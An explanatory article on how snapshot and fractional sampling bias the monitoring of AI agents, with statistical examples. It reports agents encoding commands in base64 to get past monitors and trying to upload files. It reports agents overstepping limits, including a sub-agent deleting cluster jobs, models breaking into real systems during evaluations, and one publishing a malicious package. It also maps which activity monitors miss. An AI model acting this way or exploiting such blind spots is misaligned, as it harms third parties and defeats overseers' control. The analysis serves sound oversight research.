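# How sparse, periodic monitoring of AI agents biases what overseers see

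## What gets recorded when AI agents are monitored

An AI agent is a language model that a program connects to tools so that it can edit files, run commands and send requests to other computers. Monitoring an agent means recording some of what it does and having a person or a second model check the records for mistakes, misuse or behaviour that nobody asked for. The overseers who rely on these records rarely see everything. Some look at a system at regular intervals, such as once an hour, while others examine a fraction of the recorded work. Either way, they judge all of an agent's activity from a part of it, and that part can differ systematically from the whole. Survey statisticians face the same problem when some people are more likely than others to be sampled, and much of the theory about it comes from them.

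A developer asks a coding agent to find out why a shop's checkout page fails. The agent reads four source files, runs the test suite, changes two lines in one file, runs the tests again and sends a trial order to an outside payment service. Each of these eight steps is an action, meaning one thing the agent does to its environment, whether a tool call, a command or a file change. Together they make up a session, which is the agent's whole run on one task. Real sessions can be much longer.

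The stored record of a session is its trace. A full trace contains the developer's request, every action, any output and, if the company keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote before acting. A snapshot records what is happening in a system, or what state it is in, at one moment, such as which files exist, which processes are running and who has permission to open the database. The trace of the checkout session would include the trial order, but a snapshot of the developer's machine ten minutes later would include the two changed lines and probably no sign of the order.

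How much of this reaches the overseers depends first on coverage, the share of agent activity that could be monitored at all, and then on the review rate, the share of covered activity that a person or a monitoring model examines. Suppose a company connects nine of its ten equally busy teams to a monitoring system and reviews one in five of their sessions. Coverage is 90%, the review rate is 20%, and overseers see 18% of all sessions. The chance that a particular action or session is seen is its inclusion probability. Here it is 20% for sessions in the nine connected teams and zero for those in the tenth, a difference that the 18% average hides.

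### Where activity drops out

An action can go missing because nothing captures it when it happens, because nobody keeps the record, or because the record sits in storage and nobody reviews it. The chance that overseers see it is the product of the chances of getting past each stage:

P(seen) = P(captured) × P(kept, if captured) × P(reviewed, if kept)

If a company captures 95% of actions, keeps 90% of those records and reviews 10% of what it keeps, overseers see about 8.6% of actions. Reviewing every stored record would raise that to at most 85.5%. Anyone who holds the stored traces can work out the review rate by counting, but the losses during capture and storage are harder to estimate because the missing records can't be counted.

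*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, gives a second-hand account of an incident from a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

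Which records are kept depends partly on policy. Under some customers' terms, Anthropic retains none of their data. According to rud.is, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a cyberattack can consist of requests that look harmless individually and show a pattern only when viewed together. Records can also be lost by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an eleven-month lapse that involved chats with contractors, not agents. According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of their flags, so nothing from that traffic reached review by the usual route. Anthropic still had transcripts, so it could partly make up for this by running a classifier over them afterwards, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

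Loss at the review stage is the easiest to overlook because the company already holds the evidence. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts from evaluations (tests of a model, often in a closed-off environment), and only after the fact. During some of those tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out in a letter to the company that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident then known dated from April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its stored evaluation transcripts only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that, Anthropic later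 explained, contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company identified that set only in August, while assembling transcripts for an outside reviewer.

A trace described as "reviewed" may have been examined only by a model and never opened by a person. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes two incidents in which the model inadvertently mass-deleted cluster jobs. The first monitor flagged both. A second stage, which filters out false positives before anything reaches a researcher, let neither through, probably because Anthropic had built it to look for more dangerous behaviour. The other accident of this sort was missed because there was no record of it, but these two had been recorded and flagged as suspicious.

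### What developers have disclosed

Most of the public figures are developers' statements about their own systems, and they use different denominators.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitors 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the full context: what the agent saw, its tool calls and its written reasoning. Higher-severity cases go to human review within 30 minutes. OpenAI found, among other things, that agents had encoded commands in base64, which people can't read at a glance, to get around monitors, and had tried to upload files to the public internet. A trace records such acts even when they take up one line of a long session.

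The unmonitored 0.1% was not a random share, since it came mainly from bespoke or local setups. Agents in a setup outside the monitoring system are never monitored, however high the company-wide average is. The total used to calculate this share also excludes internal agents that do work other than coding, and all customer use of the models.

Anthropic's figure from a month earlier looks far lower. The company's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, describes how it monitors Claude Code, the coding agent that its staff use most. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model ran on at least 10% of code edits and shell commands. The rest had opted out, some because they used the agent with private user data. The supervisor examines actions after they have happened and does not block them, which is called offline monitoring.

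The two companies' numbers are further apart on paper than in practice. Anthropic's 10% is a rate per action, and each time the supervisor runs, it analyses the other actions in the session as well as the latest one. Suppose that every edit or command has an independent 10% chance of triggering the supervisor, which then sees the session up to that point. An action with n more edits or commands after it enters the data with probability

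1 − 0.9^(n+1)

If a monitor has a 10% chance of reviewing the whole session so far after each action, an action followed by 39 more has a 98.5% chance of being reviewed. The chance falls to 65% for an action followed by nine more, and to 10% for the last action of the session. These assumptions are illustrative, not Anthropic's, but under any similar scheme the early part of a long session will almost certainly be reviewed, while a destructive command at the very end probably won't be.

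Far less reached a human reader. The supervisor produced on the order of 10,000 positives a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and each week a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Employees who use the agent are also reviewers in principle, because the software usually asks them to approve commands that they haven't allowed in advance. Anthropic judged this check weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious, so people stop being careful, and most users approve code changes automatically. In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic sessions with subtle attacks, but Anthropic did not test the pipeline from end to end. Automatic monitoring did not cover some internal uses of the models or any use by outside customers.

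By April, sampling rates depended on the kind of traffic. One monitor received only the model's outputs, including its reasoning. It covered all outputs from the most common scaffolds (the programs that turn a model into an agent) and 5% of other outputs that showed signs of tool use. A second monitor received both prompts and outputs. It covered everything the first monitor had flagged, 25% of the traffic in which agents from the common scaffolds called tools to act, and much smaller samples elsewhere, down to 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use and 0.02% of traffic overall. People read about 50 sessions a week. The scheme did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for reward, or most evaluations. However, Anthropic logged all reinforcement learning and most evaluations, so those records could be reviewed later.

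The share of agent activity that Anthropic monitored depends on the unit. For the second monitor and the common scaffolds, it was a quarter if only the sampled calls are counted. Because most sessions are many actions long and the monitor sees what came before each sampled call, the company could also say that it covered the majority of prompts. A summary of the August report on rud.is gives roughly half of the tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Nobody is being misleading, but a percentage without its unit is close to useless for comparing companies or following one company over time.

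In later disclosures, companies claimed wider coverage but gave fewer figures. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic said that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents. Three days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra listed universal monitoring of full sessions among the company's internal protections. OpenAI also announced monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment, which goes well beyond the March figure for internal coding. These are OpenAI's own claims, and its tests found that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Even an inclusion probability of one therefore doesn't guarantee detection.

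Google DeepMind's system had analysed roughly one million coding-agent tasks by June 2026, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). Without the total number of tasks its agents carried out, nobody can convert this count into a coverage figure or a review rate.

### Sampling by the clock and sampling a fraction

The laboratory systems described so far mostly review stored traces, which are records of events that list each action in order. Where these companies sample, they select a fraction of the traces. Clock-based snapshots are typical of infrastructure monitoring, the older practice of monitoring servers and networks. A program polls each machine at a fixed interval and records its memory use, running processes and open ports. Scheduled reviews follow the same pattern at a slower pace, as when an administrator checks access permissions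 on the first of every month.

What a record contains is separate from how overseers select it, although state is usually recorded at set times. For example, an auditor could log every command but review only the last minute of each hour, which is clock sampling of events. Another could store a snapshot of the state every hour and examine a random tenth of the snapshots.

A record of state can show that a file has changed without showing which agent changed it or how often, and it misses any file that an agent creates and deletes between two snapshots. But a snapshot can capture the effects of an agent that nobody was logging, whereas an event log records only actions that pass through the logger. No trace existed of the sub-agent that deleted the cluster's jobs, but lists of running jobs from before and after the deletion would have shown that the jobs were missing.

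The two ways of sampling also produce different biases. Suppose one agent makes a private folder public for forty seconds, and another does the same for three weeks. An hourly snapshot will almost certainly miss the first folder and will catch the second about 500 times. An overseer with only the snapshots will conclude that such openings are rare and last for weeks. Randomly reviewing one session in ten gives both agents the same chance of being selected, so over many draws the overseer sees short and long openings in their true proportions, but nine sessions in ten go unexamined, however serious their contents. If the sampling rate differs by type of traffic, as it does at Anthropic, the unweighted set of reviewed sessions over-represents whatever the company samples most heavily.

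## How periodic snapshots miss short events and over-represent long ones

An hourly snapshot has about a 1.1% chance of catching a folder that stays public for forty seconds. The folder is still public when the snapshot runs only if it opened within the previous forty seconds, which make up 40 of the 3,600 seconds in each hour.

The same reasoning works for any event, meaning an action or the visible effect that it leaves. Let T be the sampling interval and d the event's duration. An event shorter than the interval appears in a snapshot only if it starts less than d before one, and those starting points make up a fraction d/T of the interval. An event that lasts at least as long as the interval can't fit between two snapshots, so it always appears. The inclusion probability is therefore

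min(1, d/T)

The formula assumes that the event is equally likely to start at any point between two snapshots, which is false if the snapshot schedule coincides with an agent's own routine. It also assumes that a snapshot is instantaneous and records everything happening at that moment.

A long event can appear in several snapshots, and each appearance counts as one sighting. With a snapshot every 60 seconds, a 150-second event always appears in two snapshots and has a 50% chance of appearing in a third, so it averages 2.5 sightings. This average is d/T, the event's duration divided by the interval between snapshots. The chance that an event appears at all also equals d/T, but it stops rising at one, when the event is as long as the interval. The average number of sightings keeps growing with duration.

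Many of the commands that agents run finish within milliseconds. osquery, an open-source program that presents the state of a computer as database tables, fills its table of running processes only when someone queries it. Its documentation warns that this method is lossy. A process such as ps, which prints a list of running programs and exits, will almost never appear in the table, though the documentation slightly exaggerates by saying "never". If ps runs for 20 milliseconds and the query runs once a minute, each run of ps has a one in 3,000 chance of being recorded, so an agent would have to run it about 3,000 times, on average, for it to appear once.

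osquery can also record each process as it starts. A sample entry in the documentation shows curl, a program that fetches web pages, with its full command line and an event time nine seconds earlier than the time of the log entry. It makes no difference to this entry whether curl was still running nine seconds later. The price is a much larger log and some extra load on the machine. The developers explain the mechanism but report no measurements, so their documentation supports the principle and not any particular miss rate.

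### Effects that outlast the action

The duration d refers to whatever the snapshot can show. Suppose an agent runs a command that deletes one line of a configuration file. The command takes 50 milliseconds, and the line stays missing for two days until an engineer restores it. An hourly list of running processes has a one-in-72,000 chance of including the command, whereas 48 hourly copies of the file will lack the line. Like any record of state, the copies don't show who or what removed it.

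How long an event stays visible also depends on where the overseers look. The trial order in the checkout session probably left no trace on the developer's machine, but the payment service may keep a record of it for years, and a snapshot of that service's database would almost certainly include it.

An agent can also delete a temporary script as soon as it has finished with it, usually for innocent reasons, which makes a snapshot less likely to capture the script. Twelve edits to a file between two snapshots look like one change, or like none if the last edit restores the original text.

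Rocha, Masuda and Holme (2017), in *Sampling of Temporal Networks*, measured how many events can be lost when repeats are merged this way. They divided existing records of who contacted whom and when into longer windows, and kept at most one contact per pair of people per window. In a record of e-mails within a university, originally at one-hour resolution, 55-hour windows removed about 40% of the events. In a record of contacts between sex workers and their clients, originally at one-day resolution, even 63-day windows removed less than 9%, because few contacts between the same two people fell close together. The loss depends on how often contacts repeat as well as on the length of the window.

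Longer windows also made activity look more regular than it was, because they hid the short gaps within bursts. A coding agent that edits a file, fails a test and edits the file again probably produces a record more like the e-mail record than the other one. Rocha and colleagues' windows include every event that happens inside them, however brief, so their figures measure only the effect of merging events. Snapshots of running processes would also miss brief events that start and end between them.

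### A thousand events, one snapshot a minute

Suppose agents on one system produce 1,000 events in a day. Of these, 900 last two seconds, 90 last 30 seconds and ten last ten minutes. A program takes a snapshot every 60 seconds. The numbers are invented, but the mix is meant to resemble a system where agents run many quick commands and an occasional long job. The table shows the averages to expect if events start at random times relative to the snapshot schedule.

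| Duration of event | True number | Chance of appearing at least once | Distinct events seen | Sightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 900 | 1 in 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 seconds | 90 | 1 in 2 | 45 | 45 |
| 600 seconds | 10 | certain | 10 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | | 85 | 175 |

The snapshots miss 915 of the 1,000 events, including 870 two-second ones. Two-second events make up 90% of all events but only 35% of those overseers see. The share of 30-second events rises from 9% to 53%, and the share of ten-minute events rises from 1% to 12%.

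The average duration changes even more. It is 10.5 seconds across all 1,000 events, but about 87 seconds across the 85 distinct events that appear in at least one snapshot. If an analyst counts every sighting as a separate observation, each ten-minute event enters the average ten times, and the average rises to about 351 seconds. The analyst could then report that a typical event lasts nearly six minutes, even though nine in ten events last two seconds.

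Those averages assume that each event's full length is known, but a snapshot doesn't show it. A snapshot may show when an event began, which gives the time elapsed so far. At a random sighting the event is on average halfway through, so the elapsed time would average about 175 seconds. If the start time isn't shown, an overseer can count consecutive sightings, but this gives only a range. With a snapshot every minute, an event seen only once could have lasted anywhere from an instant to just under two minutes, so the two-second and 30-second events look the same.

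Collecting more data on the same schedule doesn't correct this bias. Ten similar days would produce about 850 distinct events instead of 85, in the same wrong proportions, and the larger sample might make the overseers more confident in those proportions.

Shortening the interval to ten seconds would help, catching 280 of the 1,000 events on average, 64% of them short, but it would take six times as many snapshots. To catch every two-second event, the program would have to take a snapshot every two seconds, or 43,200 a day. Lengthening the interval to ten minutes would lower the average catch to 17 or 18 events, only 17% of them short. Beyond ten minutes, the overseers would see fewer events but the proportions would stay the same, because every event is shorter than the interval and its chance of appearing is proportional to its duration.

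### What a random moment finds

A snapshot records a single moment, so longer events are more likely to appear in one. The ten longest events in the example are only 1% of all events, but they take up 6,000 of the 10,500 seconds of activity, or 57%, and therefore account for 57% of the sightings.

To put this in general terms, let D be the duration of a randomly chosen event and f(d) the density of its distribution, which describes how common each duration is. Events of duration d arise in proportion to f(d), and each of them offers d seconds in which a snapshot can land. Their share of the sightings is therefore proportional to d·f(d). Summed over all durations, d·f(d) gives the average duration E[D], and dividing by that makes the shares add up to one. Durations among sightings have the density

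d·f(d) / E[D]

and their mean is

E[D²] / E[D] = E[D] + Var(D) / E[D]

where Var(D) is the variance, a measure of how widely durations differ. In the example the average of the squared durations is 3,684.6, and dividing by 10.5 gives the 351 seconds found above.

This over-representation of long events is called length bias. Its size is the variance divided by the mean, as the second form of the equation shows. If every event had the same duration, there would be no bias. If events were equally likely to end in any given second, however long they had already lasted, the mean duration among sightings would be twice the true mean. In the example it is 33 times the true mean, because squaring the durations gives the ten long events much more weight. The ratio would be much larger on a system where most commands take a second and a few jobs run overnight.

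When each distinct event is counted once, its weight is min(d, T) instead of d, because lasting longer than the interval doesn't make an event any more likely to be counted. This is why the mean per distinct event, 87 seconds, is much closer to the true mean than the mean per sighting.

The result, called the inspection paradox, comes from renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with things that keep starting and ending. For example, if buses come at irregular intervals, a passenger who turns up at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap. The average gap that passengers experience is therefore longer than the average gap in the list of departures. Both averages are correct, but the first is taken over moments and the second over gaps.

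### Time spent and times entered

Snapshots do give an unbiased estimate of the share of time a system spends in a given state. The probability that a snapshot at a random moment catches the system in that state equals this share, whether the time consists of many short spells or one long one. If the 1,000 events in the example never overlap, some event is under way for 10,500 of the day's 86,400 seconds, or 12.2% of the time. A snapshot every minute makes 1,440 snapshots a day, of which an average of 175, also 12.2%, show an event in progress. Statisticians and epidemiologists call this share the prevalence of a state, as opposed to its frequency, which is how often the state begins.

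If each event were a period in which an agent had access to a production database, overseers could reliably estimate from the snapshots that agents had access about 12% of the time, but not how many times they obtained it. The expected number of sightings is the true number of events multiplied by their average duration and divided by the interval between snapshots. Treating 175 sightings as 175 events will therefore underestimate the true number if the interval is longer than the average event, and overestimate it if the interval is shorter.

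Classroom observers often can't write down everything a child does, so they note what is happening every few seconds. Psychologists have used simulations to test how this affects the results. *Simulation Theory Applied to Direct Systematic Observation* (Manolov and Losada, 2017) generated streams of behaviour in which the length of each episode and the gap before the next were random. It varied the average episode from 2 to 120 seconds and the interval between observations from 2 to 20 seconds, with up to 1,000 simulated sessions for each setting. The share of observations that caught the behaviour was an unbiased estimate of the share of time it took up. The number of observations that caught it underestimated how many episodes occurred when the interval was longer than the average episode, overestimated it when the interval was shorter, and was right only when the two were equal.

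With a snapshot every 10.5 seconds, which is the average event duration, the example produces 1,000 sightings on average, matching the true number of events. But about 571 of those sightings are of the ten long events, and only about 171 are of the 900 short ones. An overseer would also have to know the average duration beforehand to choose that interval.

Overseers can also count each unbroken run of positive snapshots as one event, so that a long event no longer counts ten times. According to earlier work that Manolov and Losada cite, this count is unbiased if the interval between snapshots is shorter than both the shortest event and half the shortest gap between events. For two-second events, that again means a snapshot at least every two seconds.

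Snapshot estimates can be right on average and still be far off in any single hour. *A simulated comparison of behavioural observation sampling methods* (Brereton, Tuke and Fernandez, 2022) simulated hours in which an animal did something once every ten minutes, for 3, 30 or 300 seconds at a time. It tested snapshots every 5, 50 or 500 seconds and repeated each combination 100 times. For the 3-second behaviour and the 500-second interval, the true share of time was 0.5%, and the average estimate was only about 0.2 percentage points too high. But the errors in individual hours ranged from −0.5 to +12 percentage points, because with eight snapshots in the hour, the estimate is either zero or at least one eighth. In roughly 19 hours out of 20, the snapshots miss the behaviour entirely, and in the remaining hour they make it look 25 times as common as it is. These errors nearly cancel over many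 hours, but an overseer with only one hour of data can't average them out.

One combination in the same study did show a clear bias. When the behaviour lasted 300 seconds and snapshots were 500 seconds apart, the average estimate was 7.5 percentage points below the true 50%, probably because of how the simulation was designed. Each episode had to fit within its own ten-minute block, so it was seldom under way near the edges of a block, and the few snapshots fell at fixed points within those blocks. Starting times were therefore not random relative to the snapshot schedule, so the estimated share of time was no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

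Brereton and colleagues conclude that snapshots are also suitable for measuring the frequency of brief events. This doesn't contradict Manolov and Losada, who use "frequency" in a different sense. Brereton and colleagues' "frequency" simulation uses events of exactly one second and scores each method on the percentage of seconds in which an event occurs. That percentage is a share of time, which snapshots estimate without bias whether events are short or long.

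Both teams also tested records that mark an interval if the behaviour occurs at any point in it. Someone has to watch continuously to make such a record, even though it contains only one yes or no per interval. It catches brief events that snapshots miss, but greatly overestimates the share of time they occupy. For the three-second behaviour, which truly occupied 0.5% of the time, Brereton and colleagues found that 500-second intervals gave an average overestimate of 68 percentage points. Similarly, if a dashboard coloured in every hour during which an agent touched the production database, one second of access per hour would fill the whole day. The opposite rule, which marks an interval only if the behaviour fills it completely, underestimates the share of time. Wirth, Slaven and Taylor (2013), in *Interval Sampling Methods and Measurement Error*, had compared all three methods on randomly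 placed events and, according to Brereton and colleagues' summary, found the same overestimates and underestimates.

Brereton and colleagues still think the yes-or-no record may be better for rare, brief behaviour that matters a great deal, such as a courtship display that an animal performs a few times a year. A snapshot will almost certainly miss the display, and an observer may care more about knowing that it happened than about the percentage of time it took up.

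Network engineers have the same trouble with much shorter events. Zhang, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *High-resolution Measurement of Data Center Microbursts* (2017) that operators typically collect a network switch's counts of bytes sent or packets dropped every couple of minutes. They read the counters far more often, using the switches' own processors to poll them on ten racks of servers for each type of application over one day, according to the survey *Traffic Behavior in Cloud Data Centers* (2020). They found that bursts of traffic lasting less than a millisecond accounted for most congestion, and that 90% of the bursts lasted no more than 200 microseconds.

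Checking the link once every two minutes would have a one-in-600,000 chance of catching a given 200-microsecond burst. The operators' counters are running totals, so they do include the bytes sent during a burst, but those bytes are averaged over the whole two minutes, and a link that was briefly full can look almost idle. Like the share of time in a snapshot record, the average is correct, but it doesn't show whether the traffic was steady or came in thousands of bursts. The faster polling was still periodic sampling, and it worked because the interval was short compared with the bursts.

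### When the harmful events are the short ones

None of this would matter much for safety if harm had nothing to do with duration. The overseers would see too few events, but the harmful ones would be as likely to appear as the rest. Suppose instead that 18 of the 900 two-second events in the example are harmful, and no others are. Each has a 29-in-30 chance of escaping every snapshot. If the 18 start independently of one another, the chance that all of them escape is

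(29/30)¹⁸ ≈ 0.54

Overseers see none of the 18 harmful events on 54% of such days, one on 34%, and two or more on 12%. If each event lasted 30 seconds, the chance of seeing none would be one in 262,144.

Over a hundred such days, the snapshots would catch about 8,500 distinct events, around 60 of them harmful. Overseers would therefore estimate the harmful share at 0.7%, when the true figure is 1.8%. Snapshots can also overstate the harmful share. If the ten-minute events were the harmful ones, the snapshots would catch all ten every day, and overseers would think that 12% of events were harmful when only 1% were.

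Cancer screening has a version of this problem. Fast-growing tumours cause symptoms sooner after they become detectable, so periodic tests find a disproportionate number of slow-growing ones. If slow-growing tumours are also less deadly, patients diagnosed through screening will do better on average than other cancer patients, even if early detection doesn't help them.

Some damaging acts by agents, such as deleting a table or sending a file to the wrong address, take only a moment. Other harmful events can be brief because somebody notices the harm and stops it. This second effect has been measured for internet domain names. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, distributes daily snapshots of the lists of domains under endings such as .com and .shop, and security researchers use them to look for fraud. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) looked for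 domains that appeared and disappeared between two snapshots. Because the snapshots don't include these domains, the study used the public logs of newly issued web certificates as an independent record.

From November 2023 to January 2024, the team found 6.8 million domains in those logs before they had appeared in a snapshot. About 1% of them (68,042) never appeared in one. The team calls this count a lower bound, but some of these domains may not have existed at the time, because certificate issuers can sometimes rely on a check of the domain made up to 398 days earlier. Comparison with registration records left 42,358 confirmed cases, about 0.6% of the 6.8 million. More than half of these disappeared within six hours of registration. Under the formula, a domain that lasts six hours has a one-in-four chance of appearing in a daily snapshot.

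The miss rate is only around 1%, compared with 91.5% in the example, because people normally register a domain for a year. That is hundreds of times the sampling interval, so nearly every domain is certain to appear in a snapshot. The rate is far higher among short-lived domains. The registry for .nl, the Dutch ending, gave the team its complete records, which showed 714 domains deleted within 24 hours. Snapshots had missed 334 of them, or 47%. If the snapshots were daily and registrations fell at random relative to them, a 47% miss rate would imply an average life of about 13 hours. The certificate logs revealed only 99 of the 334, so the true number of missing domains under the other endings is probably well above the confirmed count.

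The daily snapshots can also miss changes to domains that survive. About 2.5% of newly registered domains switched to different name servers, the computers that direct visitors to a site, within their first 24 hours. If a domain switches before its first snapshot, the snapshots won't show its original servers.

The evidence that the missing domains are harmful is weaker than the evidence that they are missing. Two of the largest registrars, the companies that sell domain names, told Sommese and colleagues in private that such domains are most likely malicious. They said the usual reasons for early removal were abuse, suspended accounts and credit card fraud, and that legitimate cases were very rare, but gave no numbers. Public blocklists flagged only 5% of the 42,358 confirmed cases, and 94% of those flags came after the domain was gone. The registrars may be exaggerating, but it is equally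 possible that blocklists are poor at catching anything brief, because their compilers mostly react to reports of abuse. The lists flagged 6.6% of the roughly 555,000 new domains that lasted long enough to appear in a snapshot but disappeared before the study ended, so the blocklist data give no sign that the missing domains are worse.

If the registrars are right, researchers see so little of this fraud partly because registrars remove it quickly. Deleting a fraudulent domain after three hours protects the public, but it also keeps the domain out of the daily snapshot seven times out of eight. A safeguard that stops harmful commands could distort a company's figures on its agents in the same way. If it cuts the life of each harmful process from a minute to two seconds, snapshots taken once a minute will show about a thirtieth as many of these processes, even if the agents start as many as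 before.

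## What is lost when only a fraction of sessions is reviewed

Reviewing a random tenth of complete traces avoids the length bias of snapshots, because short and long sessions are equally likely to be selected. How much reviewers miss by skipping the other nine tenths depends largely on how rare harmful sessions are.

### Whole sessions or single actions

Some monitoring systems sample actions instead of sessions, which reintroduces a form of length bias. Suppose agents complete 1,000 sessions in a day, 900 with ten actions each and 100 with 200 actions each. A random tenth of the sessions contains, on average, 90 short ones and ten long ones, which are the true proportions. In a random sample of single actions, about 69% come from the 10% of sessions that are long, because those sessions contain 20,000 of the day's 29,000 actions.

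If the system picks each action independently with probability q, a session of m actions contributes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m

If each action has a 1% chance of being sampled, a ten-action session has a 9.6% chance of appearing in the sample and a 200-action session has an 86.6% chance. With 900 short sessions and 100 long ones, overseers would see actions from about 86 short sessions and 87 long ones, and could easily conclude that the two are equally common. The average session has 29 actions, but the average sampled action comes from a session of 141. The 141 is calculated with the formula for sightings in snapshots, using the number of actions in place of duration.

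Sampling single actions is more likely than sampling whole sessions to catch a session with many harmful actions. Suppose a session contains 100 harmful actions and the company reviews 10% of activity. If it samples whole sessions, reviewers have a 10% chance of seeing all 100 harmful actions and a 90% chance of seeing none. If it samples single actions, they see about ten, and the chance of missing all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. If a session contains only one harmful action, reviewers have a 10% chance of seeing it under either method, but only those who review whole sessions also see what led up to it.

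### Evidence from sampled network traffic

Network engineers have long used the equivalent of action sampling. Data crosses the internet in small units called packets, and a busy router often records only one in a hundred or a thousand. Packets that belong to the same connection form a flow, much as actions form a session. If the router records one packet in 100, a flow of three packets has a 3% chance of appearing in the record, while a flow of 1,000 packets is almost certain to appear. Multiplying the number of sampled packets by 100 gives a fair estimate of the total, but this doesn't work for flows because the sample contains nearly all the large ones and few of the small ones.

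Many attacks consist of small flows. A computer that scans a network for weak spots may send one packet to each of 10,000 addresses, and sampling one in 100 leaves about 100 of those flows in the record.

In *Impact of Packet Sampling on Anomaly Detection Metrics*, published in 2006, Daniela Brauckhoff and colleagues used complete flow records from the outbreak of Blaster, a worm that spread between Windows computers in 2003. They reconstructed the packets, simulated increasingly sparse sampling and compared the traffic with and without the worm. Sampling hardly changed the apparent size of the outbreak in packets or bytes, but badly distorted its size in flows. It distorted entropy less, which here measures how evenly traffic is spread over features such as addresses, and entropy still exposed the worm at sparser sampling rates.

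The same year, Jianning Mai and colleagues tested how sampling affects detection in *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* They sampled packet records from a large internet backbone using four common methods, then ran three detectors on the samples, one for sudden changes in volume and two for scans. All four methods made the detectors worse, by differing amounts. One method selected whole flows at random, which removes length bias, so correcting that bias wasn't enough to preserve detection.

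The same arithmetic applies to agents, though the effects may differ in size. A sample of actions can tell overseers roughly how many commands agents run, but it could show little sign of an attack spread thinly over many short sessions. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen people use a customer's stolen account or key to attack that customer's own systems, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

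### How many harmful sessions go unseen

If a company reviews a random share r of its sessions and n of them are harmful, the chance that reviewers open at least one harmful session is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The number of harmful sessions that must occur before this chance reaches p is therefore

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − r)

If reviewers open 0.2% of sessions, 347 harmful sessions must occur before they have a 50% chance of having opened at least one, and 1,497 before they have a 95% chance.

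| Review rate | Harmful sessions for a 50% chance | Harmful sessions for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 3,466 | 14,978 |
| 0.2% | 347 | 1,497 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 25% | 3 | 11 |

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful session they open. If they recognise half, the numbers roughly double.

The total number of sessions doesn't appear in the formula, so a large sample can be less reassuring than it sounds. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times. According to rud.is, ten of the runs included unsanctioned actions against real targets on the internet. Someone who read 12 of the runs at random would have had a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that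 the company reviewed 141,006 runs from its own evaluations that month and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. A random tenth of those runs, about 14,100 transcripts, would have had only a 47% chance of including any of the six.

Defenders of sparse monitoring can argue that serious misbehaviour is unlikely to happen only once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues along these lines about reversible harm from the company's internal use of models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, roughly summarises the argument as saying that a model would have to think about such a plan so often before succeeding that Anthropic would catch it at least once. He is sceptical, partly because Anthropic did not notice the evaluation incidents until it went looking for them.

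The formula supports Anthropic's argument if there are many attempts and each has an independent chance of being reviewed. Attempts by copies of one model may not be independent, because the same circumstances could prompt all of them. If those circumstances arise only in a setup that the company doesn't monitor, it will miss every attempt, however many there are.

### Losing the sequence

Suppose an agent reads a file of passwords, packs it into an archive and sends the archive to an outside server. Each step can be routine on its own. If each action independently has a 10% chance of being selected for review, reviewers see all three steps only 0.1% of the time. They see at least one step about 27% of the time, but in about 90% of those cases they see exactly one. If whole sessions were selected at the same rate, reviewers would see all three steps together 10% of the time.

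Anthropic's research on how people use agents included traffic from customers' own programs, which reach its models through an API. The researchers had to analyse each action in that traffic without knowing what sequence it belonged to. They could link requests and follow whole workflows only for one product, Claude Code.

The steps of a harmful action can be far apart, as they were in one of the runs in which Claude broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, in an exercise against a fictional company, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In a run of 1,881 actions, the model settled on the plan by action 69, tried e-mail providers from action 85 to 300, and then looked for a phone number until about action 560. At around action 1,400, it published the package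 that real machines installed. A reviewer who saw only an attempt to open an e-mail account would have had little reason to worry.

A monitor can recover much of the sequence if each sampled action comes with the session so far, as it does for the Anthropic monitor that receives prompts as well as outputs. This works less well in very long sessions, where earlier material may be compacted, or replaced with a shorter version to save space. The Mythos 5 run was compacted twice, at about actions 870 and 1,690, so a call sampled at action 900 would probably have come with a summary of the actions before the first compaction.

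More context can also mislead. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for only about 1% of the outputs, and mostly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic's offline monitor was susceptible to the same reasoning, flagging about 1% of the run's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed it. So giving a monitor the whole record isn't always best, although someone has to keep the whole record to make that comparison.

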